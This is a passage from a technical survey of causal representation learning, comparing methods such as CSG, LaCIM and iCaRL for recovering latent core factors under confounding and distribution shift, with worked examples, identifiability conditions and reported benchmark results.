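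Behnam and Wang's graph instead has arrows from U to both the label and the input, with age and sex as examples of U. If U affects the core part of the input, the constraint can fail. Suppose tumours are clearly visible in 90% of older tumour patients and 50% of younger ones. If 80% of the tumour patients at one hospital are older, the tumour is visible in 82% of them, but if only 20% are older at another hospital, it is visible in 58%. A representation that records exactly whether a tumour is visible would violate h(X) ⊥ E given Y, and the penalty would push the model to discard some of that information. Behnam and Wang do not vary a confounder in this way in their main-text experiments, and they leave confounded-descendant and mixed structures to future work.

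## Modelling the latent factors behind the input and the label

The penalties and environment constraints described so far act on a predictor but do not identify which part of its representation corresponds to S. Another approach models the process that produced the data, with S and V as explicit variables, and then predicts the label from S alone. This helps only if the learned S is the real core factor.

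### What it means to identify a latent factor

A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters. If θ and θ′ are two settings of the parameters, the strict definition is that

p_θ(x, y) = p_θ′(x, y) for all x and y implies θ = θ′.

Latent factors never meet this definition exactly. Suppose the true factors are the roundness s of an object and the brightness v of the scene. A model that learns 2s and v³ has found both factors, since only their scales differ, but one that learns s + v and v has not, because its first number mixes roundness with brightness. A decoder can still produce exactly the same images from the second model's numbers, by subtracting v from s + v to recover s.

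Fitting the images well generally does not rule out such mixtures if the model is flexible and there are no labels, environments or other restrictions. Labels help because a label that depends on roundness alone is easier to predict from s than from s + v.

Identifiability theorems specify which ambiguities remain. If the factors are identified up to a permutation, the model may learn them in a different order. If they are identified up to a pointwise transformation, each learned number is an invertible function of one true factor, such as its logarithm. Weaker theorems guarantee only that the learned S, taken as a block, carries the same information as the true S, so its individual coordinates may be combinations of the true ones.

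The three models below all build on the variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder q(s, v | x) guesses the latent factors behind an input, and a decoder p(x | s, v) reconstructs the input from them. Computing the exact probability of an input would mean summing over every possible value of the factors, so training maximizes a lower bound instead:

log p(x) ≥ average over q of [ log p(x, s, v) − log q(s, v | x) ].

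The two sides are equal when the encoder gives the correct probabilities of s and v for each input.

### A single training environment

The Causal Semantic Generative model (CSG) of Liu and colleagues has arrows from S and V to the input X, and an arrow from S to the label Y. An undirected link joins S and V, which allows for a confounder without modelling one. The factorization is

p(s, v, x, y) = p(s, v) · p(x | s, v) · p(y | s).

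Only the prior p(s, v) may change between environments. For example, desks might appear mostly in offices in one data set and mostly in bedrooms in another, but a desk in a bedroom looks the same in both and gets the same label.

Training has to produce a predictor as well as a model of the images, so the objective includes the label:

maximize the average of log q(y | x) + (1 / q(y | x)) · E_q[ p(y | s) · log( p(s, v) · p(x | s, v) / q(s, v | x) ) ].

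E_q averages over the encoder's guesses, and q(y | x) is the average of p(y | s) over the same guesses. The first term is the negative of the ordinary log loss. The second term rewards latent factors that explain the image and agree with the label. Liu and colleagues reduce the weight of the second term because an image has far more dimensions than a label.

#### Predicting with an independent prior

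When an image is ambiguous, the prediction can depend on the prior. Suppose S and V are yes-or-no variables that agree 90% of the time in training. An image shows V clearly, but its blurred object fits S = 1 only slightly better than S = 0, with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4. If V = 1, the training prior gives odds of 0.9 × 0.6 to 0.1 × 0.4, so the probability of S = 1 is 93%. If V = 0, the probability of S = 1 is only 14% for the same blurred object.

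For new environments, Liu and colleagues replace p(s, v) with p(s) · p(v), which removes the correlation between s and v. The probability is then 60% whatever the background. This version, CSG-ind, needs no data from the new environment. If unlabelled images from that environment are available, another version, CSG-DA, uses them to estimate the new prior and keeps p(x | s, v) and p(y | s) fixed.

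#### Conditions for recovering S

Liu and colleagues prove that a CSG that reproduces p(x, y) exactly has a learned S equivalent to the true S as a block, with no V mixed in. The learned V may still contain information about S. The theorem requires:

- X = f(S, V) + noise, where f is invertible and smooth
- a label whose distribution depends on S through a function g that never gives two values of S the same result
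- a prior under which S and V are not deterministically related
- image noise that is either vanishingly small or of a suitable type, such as normal noise

The condition on the prior excludes the case where every desk is in an office and every bed is in a bedroom, because it would then be impossible to tell whether the label refers to the furniture or the room.

The result depends heavily on the condition that g is one-to-one. If an image has no noise, P(Y | X) equals g(S) and therefore determines S. Ordinary training with unlimited data would learn the same P(Y | X), so it would also ignore V. The generative model is more useful when images are noisy, because it can separate the noise from the factors and then change the prior. The condition on g is also strict. With a yes-or-no label, g(S) is a single probability, so S can have only one continuous dimension.

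A further theorem bounds the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the best one in a new environment. To leading order, the bound is proportional to σ⁴ times a measure of how much the prior has changed, where σ² is the variance of the image noise. If CSG-DA fits the unlabelled test images exactly, its predictions are optimal.

#### Results on shifted digits and photographs

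In the main experiment, the task was to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. In training, zeros were about five pixels left of centre and ones about five pixels right. These are the accuracies on two test sets without that pattern:

| Test images | Ordinary training | CSG | CSG-ind | CSG-DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits centred | 42.9% | 81.4% | 82.6% | 97.6% |
| Digits shifted at random | 47.8% | 61.7% | 62.3% | 72.0% |

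Most of the improvement came from the model itself. The independent prior added about one point, less than the variation between runs. Five existing methods that also used unlabelled test images did no better than ordinary training, because they strengthened the misleading position feature.

Gains on photographs were smaller. On PACS, with the other three styles pooled for training, CSG-ind raised accuracy from 77.9% to 84.6% on cartoons but only from 88.1% to 88.6% on art. A version that did not separate S from V did worse in every comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest that the method works best when V varies widely for each value of S, as position does in the digit experiment.

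### Several environments and a discrete confounder

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, include the confounder U explicitly in their model, LaCIM. Its graph is V ← U → S → Y, with S and V together producing X. U takes a finite number of values. The environment E can change how common those values are and how they affect S and V. For instance, photographers differ in when they go out, and the weather then affects both which animals they photograph and whether there is snow on the ground.

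In environment e, the factorization is

p_e(s, v, x, y) = [ Σᵤ P_e(u) · p_e(s | u) · p_e(v | u) ] · p(x | s, v) · p(y | s).

The objective sums a bound like CSG's over the environments. All environments share the decoder and the label predictor, but each has its own prior and encoder. A new environment has no trained encoder, so the method searches for the values of s and v that best reconstruct each test image through the shared decoder. It then predicts the label from s.

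The theorem recovers each component of S and V up to permutation and pointwise transformation, without mixing S with V. It also recovers p(y | s). This is a stronger result than CSG's, which recovers S only as a block. It requires, among other things, additive noise, invertible mechanisms, and distributions of S and V given U that belong to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution. The components must also be independent of each other given U and E.

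The environments must also differ enough. If there are m environments and U has R values, the table of probabilities P_e(u) must have rank R. Two environments with U = 1 in 50% and 90% of cases satisfy this for a two-valued U, but two environments with the same share do not. A similar condition on how U and E affect S and V implies that

m ≥ R and m · R ≥ max(k_S · q_S, k_V · q_V) + 1,

where q is the number of dimensions and k the number of parameters for each dimension. If S has ten normally distributed dimensions with two parameters each, and V has no more, m · R must be at least 21. That takes 11 environments if U has two values, but five can be enough if U has five. More values of U help here only if there are at least as many environments.

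In the 2021 published version, *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts*, Sun, Wu and colleagues add that no method can identify S if S is a deterministic function of V. They also extend the theorem to categorical labels and more general distributions by showing that an identifiable model can approximate the data distribution as closely as desired. This does not by itself guarantee that the model's latent factors will be close to the true ones.

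#### Recovery and accuracy

Simulations allow a comparison with the true factors. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned factor with a true one so that the average correlation is as high as possible. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. Sun and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the number of environments:

| Training data | MCC for S | MCC for V |
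|---|---|---|
| Five environments pooled, sources ignored | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Three environments | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Five environments | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Knowing the sources helped with both factors. Further experiments tested accuracy on photographs of cats and dogs on grass or snow (NICO), on Colored MNIST, and on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, mild impairment or neither. The scans were divided into environments by patients' age or by tau, a protein marker of the disease.

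| Task | Ordinary training | IRM | VAE without separate S and V | LaCIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO, 8 environments | 60.3% | 61.4% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| NICO, 14 environments | 59.3% | 62.8% | 64.3% | 66.4% |
| Colored MNIST, no flipped labels | 91.9% | 92.9% | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| Brain scans, environments by age | 62.1% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Brain scans, environments by tau | 64.3% | 65.2% | 66.6% | 67.3% |

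LaCIM did best in every row, but it beat an otherwise similar VAE that doesn't separate S from V by only 0.7 to 3.0 points. In another test, Sun and colleagues pasted animals from some NICO photographs onto scenes from others. LaCIM classified 55% of the 120 images correctly, and the other methods 49% or 50%. Guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about 4.6 points, so this difference could be chance.

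The Colored MNIST figures are not comparable with those for the usual version, which flips a quarter of the labels. Sun and colleagues place that version outside the main scope of their model.

### Allowing the label to cause some factors

*Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues; the published version of *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*) proposes a model in which the label may cause some latent factors. S contains the label's direct causes, and V contains every other latent factor, including the label's effects. The latent factors may affect each other in any way that does not form a loop, and the environment may affect all of them. The mechanisms that generate the input, p(x | s, v), and the label, p(y | s), must stay the same across environments.

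The method, iCaRL, begins without knowing which factors belong to S. It fits

p(x, s, v | y, e) = p(x | s, v) · p(s, v | y, e),

so the prior depends on both the label and the environment. Writing z for all the latent factors together, the prior has the form

p(z | y, e) = Q(z) · exp[ T(z) · λ(y, e) ] / C(y, e),

where T(z) is a list of functions of the factors, λ sets their weights for each label and environment, Q is a fixed base function, and C makes the probabilities add up to one. T includes the output of a neural network, so the factors can remain dependent even when the label and environment are known. Earlier identifiable VAEs did not allow this.

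Training has three phases. The first fits the VAE. Because C is hard to compute, the method fits the prior by score matching, which matches the slope of the log-density rather than the density itself. The second phase uses statistical tests to identify the direct causes of the label, and the third trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from those causes. For an image from a new environment, the method searches for latent factors that reconstruct it, as LaCIM does.

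According to the theorem, unlimited data determine the latent factors up to permutation and pointwise transformation. The theorem requires additive noise, a one-to-one decoder, and at least k + 1 combinations of label and environment with sufficiently different priors, where k is the length of T(z). Each factor contributes at least two entries to T(z), so a model with ten factors needs at least 21 combinations. Lu and colleagues used ten factors in their Colored MNIST experiment, but two labels and two training environments give only four combinations, so the theorem does not cover that experiment.

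#### Finding the causes, and which confounders are allowed

In the second phase, the method tests every pair of latent factors and keeps the pairs whose dependence increases when the label is known. Only pairs in which both factors cause the label should show this increase, because the label is then a collider between them. The tests require the label to have at least two causes, so a label with a single cause needs separate treatment.

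V may be confounded with the label if the common cause is the environment or another latent factor in the model, such as a part of S that also influences V. Lu and colleagues assume no other unobserved confounders among the latent factors, the label, the input and the environment.

In the earlier example, S → Y ← U → V, a confounder acts directly on the label. S and V are independent but become dependent once the label is known, so the tests would wrongly classify V as a cause. If U also left a trace in the input and the model recovered it, the classifier would use U because it is a direct cause of the recorded label, even if U were only a hospital's labelling habits.

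#### Results

On Colored MNIST and a version with pictures of clothes, both with a quarter of the labels flipped, the test accuracies were:

| Data set | Ordinary training | IRM | iCaRL | Ordinary training on grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5% | 62.8% | 68.8% | 71.4% |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5% | 55.3% | 73.6% | 74.7% |

On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, iCaRL scored 81.8%, LaCIM 78.4% and ordinary training 77.4%. Lu and colleagues attribute part of iCaRL's lead over LaCIM to LaCIM's assumption that the latent factors are independent once the environment is known.

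A regression experiment gave a more mixed result. The target depended on one latent factor and caused another, whose noise was far larger in the test environment. When a neural network generated the input from the two factors, the mean squared test error was 220.8 for ordinary training, 149.6 for IRM and 28.2 for iCaRL. But iCaRL's training error was only 0.29, so it still relied on the unstable factor to some extent. With an ordinary VAE in its first phase, iCaRL had a test error of 1,175. When the input consisted of the factors themselves or a linear mixture of them, ordinary training and IRM had almost no error, while iCaRL had an error of about 1.

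### Recovery when the conditions hold only approximately

Real data rarely meet all the conditions of these theorems. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) points out that some identifiability results fail under arbitrarily small violations of their assumptions. It also proves that the latent factors can be approximately recovered in one class of problems, where the factors are independent and the mapping from them to the input nearly preserves small distances.

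*CausalVerse* (2025) tested representation-learning methods on simulated physical scenes that did not satisfy the methods' assumptions. Besides MCC, it reports R², the share of variation in the true factors that the learned representation can explain. These are averages over three kinds of scene:

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A method that uses changes between environments | 0.58 | 0.91 |
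| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |

The high R² values mean that the representations contained most of the information about the factors. The low MCC values mean that individual numbers in the representations did not correspond to individual factors. Contrastive learning, which compares related examples, is designed to recover only blocks of factors, so its low MCC does not mean that it failed. Prediction from S depends mainly on whether S and V are in separate blocks, which neither average measures.

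The scores depend on assumptions about the structure of the factors and the encoder. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every identifiability metric it examined fails in at least one common setting where those assumptions don't hold. On Colored MNIST, Lu and colleagues had no true factors to compare with, so they computed MCC between models trained from different starting points. A high score there means that the models learned similar factors, but these could be the same mixture of the true ones.

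Separating factors by environment alone can also leave some information about the label in the environment-dependent part. Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, trained a VAE without labels on images of digits, with a white square in a different corner for each environment. The model assumes that the invariant and environment-dependent factors are independent, which holds in these data. A classifier identified the digit with 84.5% accuracy from the invariant part and 36.2% from the environment-dependent part, compared with about 10% for guessing.

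### If the label produces V but the model has no such arrow

CSG and LaCIM both assume that the label Y is independent of V once S is known, because the only arrow into Y comes from S. This independence generally fails when the label produces V. The following calculation comes from the models' equations, not from an experiment.

Take the earlier label-caused example, S → Y → V, in which S agrees with a balanced label 75% of the time and V agrees with it 90% of the time. Suppose the input shows both S and V perfectly. The true probabilities of a positive label are:

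| | V = 1 | V = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| S = 0 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

The model must predict the label from its learned S alone. If the learned S equals the true S, the model can output only two probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25. To match all four entries, the learned S needs four values, one for each combination of S and V. The prior and decoder are flexible enough to reproduce the same images whichever way the model divides the information, so only the fit to the label distinguishes the options:

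| What the learned S contains | Log loss | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if V agrees with the label only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true S only | 0.56 | 75% | 75% |
| V only | 0.33 | 90% | 10% |
| Both S and V | 0.28 | 90% | 10% |

The best fit puts all the information about V into the learned S. If the learned S can take only two values, the best fit sets it equal to V. The resulting model is as fragile as one trained in the ordinary way, but it treats the fragile feature as the cause of the label. It also reproduces p(x, y) exactly, so checking its fit in the training environment would not reveal the problem. The identifiability theorem does not apply, because the model cannot represent the true process with the true S.

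An independent prior does not help here. It changes the inference only when the input leaves some doubt about the latent factors, and this input reveals the learned S completely.

Using several environments, as LaCIM does, would make the misfit visible but might not prevent it. Suppose V agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another of equal size. If the learned S contains V, no single p(y | s) fits both environments perfectly. But including V still lowers the average log loss from about 0.56 to about 0.35, so maximizing likelihood favours including it, whereas IRM's penalty discourages it.

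The same argument applies if the label causes both S and V, or if a confounder acts on the label directly. In the earlier example of a direct effect, the probability of a positive label also took four different values, so the best fit would again include information about V in the learned S. A model built for confounded data can therefore fail if the confounder affects the label by a different route from the one the model assumes.

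The harm this does depends on how closely the label follows S. If S agreed with the label 99% of the time, the learned S would still absorb V, but its predictions would follow the true S, because odds of 99 to 1 outweigh odds of 9 to 1. If S determined the label exactly, the models' independence assumption would hold even for a label-caused V. This is the case in Sun and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST, where no labels are flipped.

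### If a confounder produces V but the model has an arrow from the label

The reverse mistake is to fit a model with the arrow Y → V to confounded data. Grunenwald and colleagues write the usual anti-causal assumption as

P_e(X, Y) = P(X | Y) · P_e(Y),

which allows only label shift between environments. Such a model can still fit a single confounded data set perfectly, so the error appears only when the confounder shifts.

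In the earlier two-hospital example, 9% of patients at Mount Sinai and 1% at the other hospital have pneumonia. If the label is accurate, the image's look reveals the hospital, and each hospital supplies half the training images, then the fitted model learns that 90% of positive cases and 48% of negative cases have the Mount Sinai look.

Now let Mount Sinai supply only a tenth of the images, so that the overall rate of pneumonia falls from 5% to 1.8%. A model that keeps P(V | Y) fixed and updates the label frequency with Bayes' rule gives these probabilities from the look alone:

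| Look of the image | True probability of pneumonia | Original model | Model after updating the label frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 9% | 9% | 3.3% |
| NIH | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |

The update makes both predictions nearly three times too low because it treats the fall in cases as a sign that the disease has become rarer, when in fact the mix of hospitals changed. This is the generative version of the failure of label-shift correction described earlier.

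Unlabelled data can reveal the mistake in this example. The model implies that between 48% and 90% of images have the Mount Sinai look, whatever the label frequency, but the actual share is 10%. After a smaller shift, the share could fall within that range and the mistake would go undetected. If Mount Sinai supplied 60% of the images, for example, the model would estimate that 29% of patients had pneumonia, when the true figure would be 5.8%.

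iCaRL avoids this particular error because its prior depends on the environment as well as the label, so it does not treat P(V | Y) as stable. It still relies on its tests to exclude V from the causes, and an unmodelled confounder can mislead them.

### Experiments with wrong graphs

Recent experiments on wrong causal graphs mostly use models that generate images or estimate causal effects, not CSG, LaCIM or iCaRL. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, generated coloured digits in which stroke thickness affected brightness and brightness affected colour. They compared three ways of editing an image. The first changes only the chosen property, the second also changes every property correlated with it, and the third uses a causal model to change only the chosen property and the properties it affects.

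They scored each edit by its log-likelihood under the true process, where higher is better. When they changed thickness, brightness should have changed too, and the model that keeps everything fixed did worse than the one that updates correlated properties (−7.03 compared with −4.17). When they changed brightness, thickness should have stayed the same, and the model that keeps everything fixed did better (−2.19 compared with −5.25). With the correct graph, the causal model did about as well as the better alternative in each case. When they reversed its arrows, it did only as well as the worse one.

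Ibrahim and colleagues also generated chest X-rays to balance a biased training set, assuming that age affects fluid around the lungs. The model that updates correlated properties changed a patient's apparent age whenever it added or removed fluid, which strengthened the correlation between age and disease. On X-rays from a different collection, the AUC gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.087 without synthetic images. Newly sampled images reduced it to 0.070 when they came from this model, 0.052 from the causal model and 0.055 from the model that keeps other properties fixed. Avoiding a false effect of disease on age therefore reduced the gap more than modelling the true effect of age on disease.

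*Causal-Adapter* (2025) presents a method for editing images with a text-to-image model and similarly compares no graph, a wrong graph and the correct one. On brain scans, the correct graph better preserved the expected relation between the brain and its fluid-filled ventricles.

Other work confirms that the error may not be detectable from the data. *Use What You Know* (2026) studies a model that receives a causal graph along with the data. If the graph gives the wrong direction between two variables, the model computes the effect that would be correct if that direction were true, because observational data alone cannot reveal the mistake. *Position* (2025) reports a related test of CausalNF, a generative causal model, on two processes with the same observed distribution. CausalNF consistently learned one of them, so its errors were large whenever the other was the true process. Getting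 the same answer from repeated training is therefore not evidence that it is right.

#### Learning the structure along with the representation

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) presents SaCRL, a method meant to work without choosing a graph in advance. For each of the three families in Wang and Veitch's analysis, SaCRL uses a measure called HSIC to calculate how badly a representation h(X) violates that family's condition: h(X) ⊥ E given Y, Y ⊥ E given h(X), or h(X) ⊥ E. HSIC is zero when two variables are independent and positive otherwise. During training, the method gives more weight to whichever condition the representation can satisfy more easily while still predicting the label.

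Enforcing the wrong independence condition can reduce accuracy. Suppose S causes the label Y, Y agrees with S 75% of the time, and S is 1 in half the cases at one hospital and a tenth at another. Among cases with Y = 1, S is then 1 in 75% at the first hospital and 25% at the second. If E is the hospital, enforcing h(X) ⊥ E given Y would force the representation h(X) to discard information about S, even though the relationship between S and Y is exactly the same at both hospitals (Y ⊥ E given S).

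Behnam and Wang prove that, with enough data, the method identifies the correct structure if the environments differ in ways that make the structures distinguishable. They report that it recovered the true structure on synthetic and partly synthetic data and, on Colored MNIST, beat methods that use a fixed condition. But the usual Colored MNIST has balanced labels and the same relation between shape and label in every environment. A representation that contains only shape therefore satisfies all three conditions, so high accuracy there does not show that the method found the right graph.

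## What cannot be recovered when a confounder is present

The theorems behind CSG, LaCIM and iCaRL, the three models in the previous section, each restrict how a confounder can act. What is possible in other cases depends on the goal. Four goals often go under the single name of causal representation learning:

- recovering the core factor S, which is all that a predictor needs if it should not depend on V
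- recovering the non-causal factor V, for example to edit it in an image
- recovering the confounder U, or at least its distribution, to correct for a change in its prevalence
- recovering the arrows among them, which determine what an intervention would do

A method can reach one of these goals and miss the others. Suppose a collection of photographs has equal numbers of apples and bananas. The type of fruit is U, and the label is whether the fruit would roll, which depends on whether it is round (S). Redness (V) has no effect on rolling, but apples are usually round and red, and bananas are usually neither. S and V each match the type of fruit 94.7% of the time, independently of each other, so they match each other 90% of the time, as in the earlier coin example.

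Knowing S and V exactly for every photograph is not enough to recover U. When S and V agree, they almost certainly indicate the type of fruit, but in the 10% of cases where they disagree, both types are equally likely. The best guess is right 94.7% of the time, and more photographs would not improve it. The distribution of U cannot be recovered either, because the joint frequencies of S and V provide only three free numbers, and describing how common each type is and how it affects each factor takes five. The proxies discussed earlier can supply the missing equations.

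*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up for causal representation learning. Each latent factor is a function of its direct causes and its own noise, and an unknown function turns the factors into the input. The noise terms are independent of each other, so no variable outside the model affects two factors, and a confounder must be one of the factors in the model. Theorems about latent factors usually also assume that the input determines every factor, so the confounder must leave its own trace in the input. The X-ray graph doesn't fit this set-up because it has no arrow from U to X.

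### Why independent coordinates fail

Many methods that learn without labels push the coordinates of the representation to be statistically independent. Liu, Yuan and colleagues point out in *C-Disentanglement* (2023) that this amounts to assuming the factors have no common cause.

One way to encode the fruit photographs records whether the fruit is round and whether it is red. Another records whether it is round and whether its shape and colour "match", meaning that it is both round and red or neither. Both encodings contain the same information, so a decoder can reconstruct the photographs equally well from either. The table shows how often the second coordinate is "yes".

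| Second coordinate | All fruit, if round | All fruit, if not round | Apples only, if round | Apples only, if not round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 90% | 10% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Match | 90% | 90% | 94.7% | 5.3% |

Across all fruit, roundness is independent of "match" but not of redness. A method that enforces independence therefore prefers the wrong pair, roundness and "match", however much data it has. These two features also don't control separate properties, because changing "round" while holding "match" fixed changes the colour too.

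### Requiring independent supports

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2024) replaces independence with the weaker requirement that each coordinate capture a feature that does not affect the others, although the features may correlate. If the confounder makes no combination of values impossible, such features have independent supports, meaning that the values one feature can take do not depend on the value of another, even if some combinations are rare.

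Now measure roundness and redness on scales from 0 to 1, and suppose they have equal variances. If every combination occurs, a scatter plot of the two fills a square. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, however strongly S and V correlate, because

Cov(S + V, S − V) = Var(S) − Var(V) = 0.

But the supports of the sum and difference are not independent. When the sum is 1, the difference can be anything from −1 to 1, but when the sum is 2, the difference can only be 0. Wang and Jordan's independence-of-support score (IOSS) measures this kind of dependence, and a training penalty can discourage it. The score needs only one data set and no record of the confounder.

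Wang and Jordan prove that representations with a bounded range and independent supports are identifiable under suitable conditions. Some restriction is needed because the wrong pair of factors can also have independent supports. For example, we could replace redness with a percentile that ranks each fruit's redness among equally round fruit. The percentile runs from 0 to 1 at every level of roundness, so roundness and the percentile have independent supports. This percentile is a continuous version of "match". With yes-or-no factors, all four combinations of "round" and "match" occur, so their supports are independent too.

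Liu, Yuan and colleagues object that independent supports are necessary but not sufficient for causal separation. For example, if a binary feature V copies a binary label Y 90% of the time, all four combinations of V and Y occur, so their supports are independent even though Y causes V.

In practice, a sample may miss a rare combination. If the combination makes up 0.1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and the support will then appear to have a corner missing. If S and V always occur together, as in the earlier desk and office example, Wang and Jordan's supervised method, CAUSAL-REP, captures neither.

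### Conditioning on an assumed confounder

Another approach is to require independence within each type of fruit. This selects the right pair, because the last two columns of the fruit table show that among apples alone, redness is independent of roundness but "match" is not.

*C-Disentanglement* uses this idea. The user chooses a recorded variable C to stand in for the confounder, and the method requires independence within each value of C. The justification is the adjustment formula

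P(V | do(S = s)) = Σ_c P(V | S = s, C = c) · P(C = c),

which holds if C includes every confounder and no effect of the factors. If C says nothing about the confounder, the requirement reduces to ordinary independence and fails. If C captures only part of the confounding, some correlation remains, but the true factors come closer to meeting the requirement. Irrelevant information in C does not invalidate the formula.

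The condition about effects is easy to violate. If annotators named each fruit by its shape and colour, the recorded type would be a common effect of the two, and conditioning on it could create a correlation between them.

The paper's version for variational autoencoders, cdVAE, gives each value of C its own normal distribution of latent factors. Liu, Yuan and colleagues tested it on computer-generated images of simple objects, with colour and shape correlated in half the training images. cdVAE scored 31.9 on how well the learned factors matched the true ones, compared with 26.8 for CAUSAL-REP and 21.9 for an ordinary VAE. In the test on the CelebA celebrity photographs, C recorded only whether the person wore glasses. cdVAE's reconstruction error was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the next best method.

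These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method identifies the true factors. Its theorem proves that uncorrelated normal coordinates within each group meet the requirement, but it doesn't prove that only the true factors meet it. The method encourages unit variances in every group, and rotating all the coordinates by the same angle preserves both the variances and the lack of correlation. The prior therefore can't distinguish S and V from rotated mixtures of them. The user must also choose C from domain knowledge, and C must have a finite number of values.

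### Why invariance alone does not identify the factors

Data from several environments contain more information than a single data set. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) ask whether invariance across environments is enough to recover latent factors, and study a very favourable case. The factors may cause the label, but the label causes none of them, and the input determines every factor. For every possible combination of factor values, an intervention in some environment sets the factors to those values. Such interventions would cut any arrow from a confounder to the factors, so the difficulty of recovering the factors is not due to confounding.

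Let h be the function that recovers the true factors from the input, and let w be the mechanism that maps those factors to the average label. Then w ∘ h is the unique predictor with the smallest worst-case squared error. If another predictor gave a different answer for some input, an intervention could set the factors to the values that produced that input, and that predictor's error would exceed the unavoidable noise.

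But the two parts of this predictor are not unique. For any invertible function Ψ,

w ∘ h = (w ∘ Ψ⁻¹) ∘ (Ψ ∘ h).

The representation Ψ ∘ h mixes the factors, and the classifier w ∘ Ψ⁻¹ reverses the mixing before applying w. Together they make the same predictions as w ∘ h in every environment, so no amount of data can show which representation contains the true factors. For instance, if Y = S + noise and the representation contains the earlier mixture, S + V and V, the classifier can recover S by subtracting V from S + V.

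Requiring a linear classifier does not solve the problem, since the classifier in this example is already linear. Bing and colleagues prove that with d factors, a linear classifier constrains only one dimension of the representation, and the other d − 1 can undergo any invertible transformation. When Y depends on S alone, the coordinates S and V³ predict Y as well as S and V do.

None of this harms prediction, which depends only on the combined function. S can even be recovered from the prediction under CSG's one-to-one condition, but the objective does not identify V.

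### Recovering what stays the same

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) gives a theorem about what invariance can identify, which covers 30 earlier results as special cases. The theorem applies when a block of factors shares a known kind of property across two or more data sets. For example, the block has the same values in paired views, such as two photographs of the same object, and may have the same distribution across environments.

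The method learns a block of coordinates that has the shared property and keeps all the information from the true block. The theorem guarantees that the learned block contains nothing else, as long as including any other factor would break the property.

The factors outside the block are generally not identifiable. Suppose two photographs of each fruit show the same shape but different colours, because the fruit ripened in between. The method can recover the shape, S, but the rest of the representation could record either "red" or "match", since either one combined with S is enough to reconstruct the colour.

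Yao and colleagues note that the remaining factors can still be identifiable if they are independent of the recovered block and the representation keeps all the information in the input. Confounding violates the independence condition. In the fruit example, requiring the rest to be independent of S would select "match" instead of V. To recover V as well, we need a second comparison in which V stays the same and S changes, or an intervention that randomizes V and so removes its correlation with S.

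There may be no block whose distribution is invariant across environments. If the confounder U acts through S (V ← U → S → Y), a change in the prevalence of U changes the distributions of both S and V. If U acts directly on the label (V ← U → Y ← S), the distribution of S stays the same, and invariance can help isolate S. Methods that use paired views work in either case because they compare values within a pair.

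The shared property doesn't need a causal explanation. Yao and colleagues simulated a chain of three factors and replaced the middle factor's values with new random ones, while the third factor still depended on the original values. No real intervention would do this, but the method still recovered the first and third factors with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87. Finding which factors cause which requires further causal assumptions.

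On CausalVerse, the simulated scenes described earlier, Li and colleagues found that the benefit of a causal constraint depends strongly on whether the training task is to reconstruct the input, compare related examples or fill in missing parts.

### Recovering the arrows among latent factors

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, recover the full causal graph of the latent factors without knowing which mechanisms changed between environments. Several may change at once, and no change needs to remove an arrow. Their result assumes that:

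- the same smooth, invertible function turns the factors into the input in every environment
- the causal graph has no loops and is the same everywhere, and the factors have no independences beyond those the graph implies
- each factor is a function of its direct causes plus normal noise, whose size may also depend on those causes
- the mechanisms change enough between environments, which is impossible if they are all linear

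The procedure first finds a factor that has no effects on other factors. When the noise has constant variance σ², such a factor Zᵢ enters the log-probability only through

−(Zᵢ − fᵢ(direct causes))² / (2σ²).

The second derivative of this term with respect to Zᵢ is the constant −1/σ², so higher derivatives are zero. A factor that causes others also appears in the mechanisms of its effects, so its second derivative generally varies if those mechanisms are nonlinear. Third derivatives can therefore show which factor comes last in the causal order. Its direct causes are the factors it still depends on once all the others are known. The procedure then repeats the search among the remaining factors.

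The required number of environments is at least

3n + 3m + t − 2k + 1,

where n is the number of factors, m is the number of pairs that remain dependent given all the other factors, t is the number of triangles those pairs form, and k is the number of factors without effects. For the graph S ← U → V, with U included as a latent factor, this gives 9 + 6 + 0 − 4 + 1 = 12 environments.

The individual factors are harder to recover than the arrows. A learned factor may be mixed with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes it shares with all of its effects. If it has no effects, all of its direct causes are surrounding parents. In S ← U → V, the method can therefore recover U unmixed, up to a transformation, but the learned S and V may each contain information about U. A predictor that uses the learned S could still depend on the confounder U.

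U must also be continuous, which rules out a variable such as hospital identity. Leaving U out of the model does not help, because S and V would still correlate. To represent that correlation, a graph with only these two factors would need an arrow between them, even though neither causes the other.

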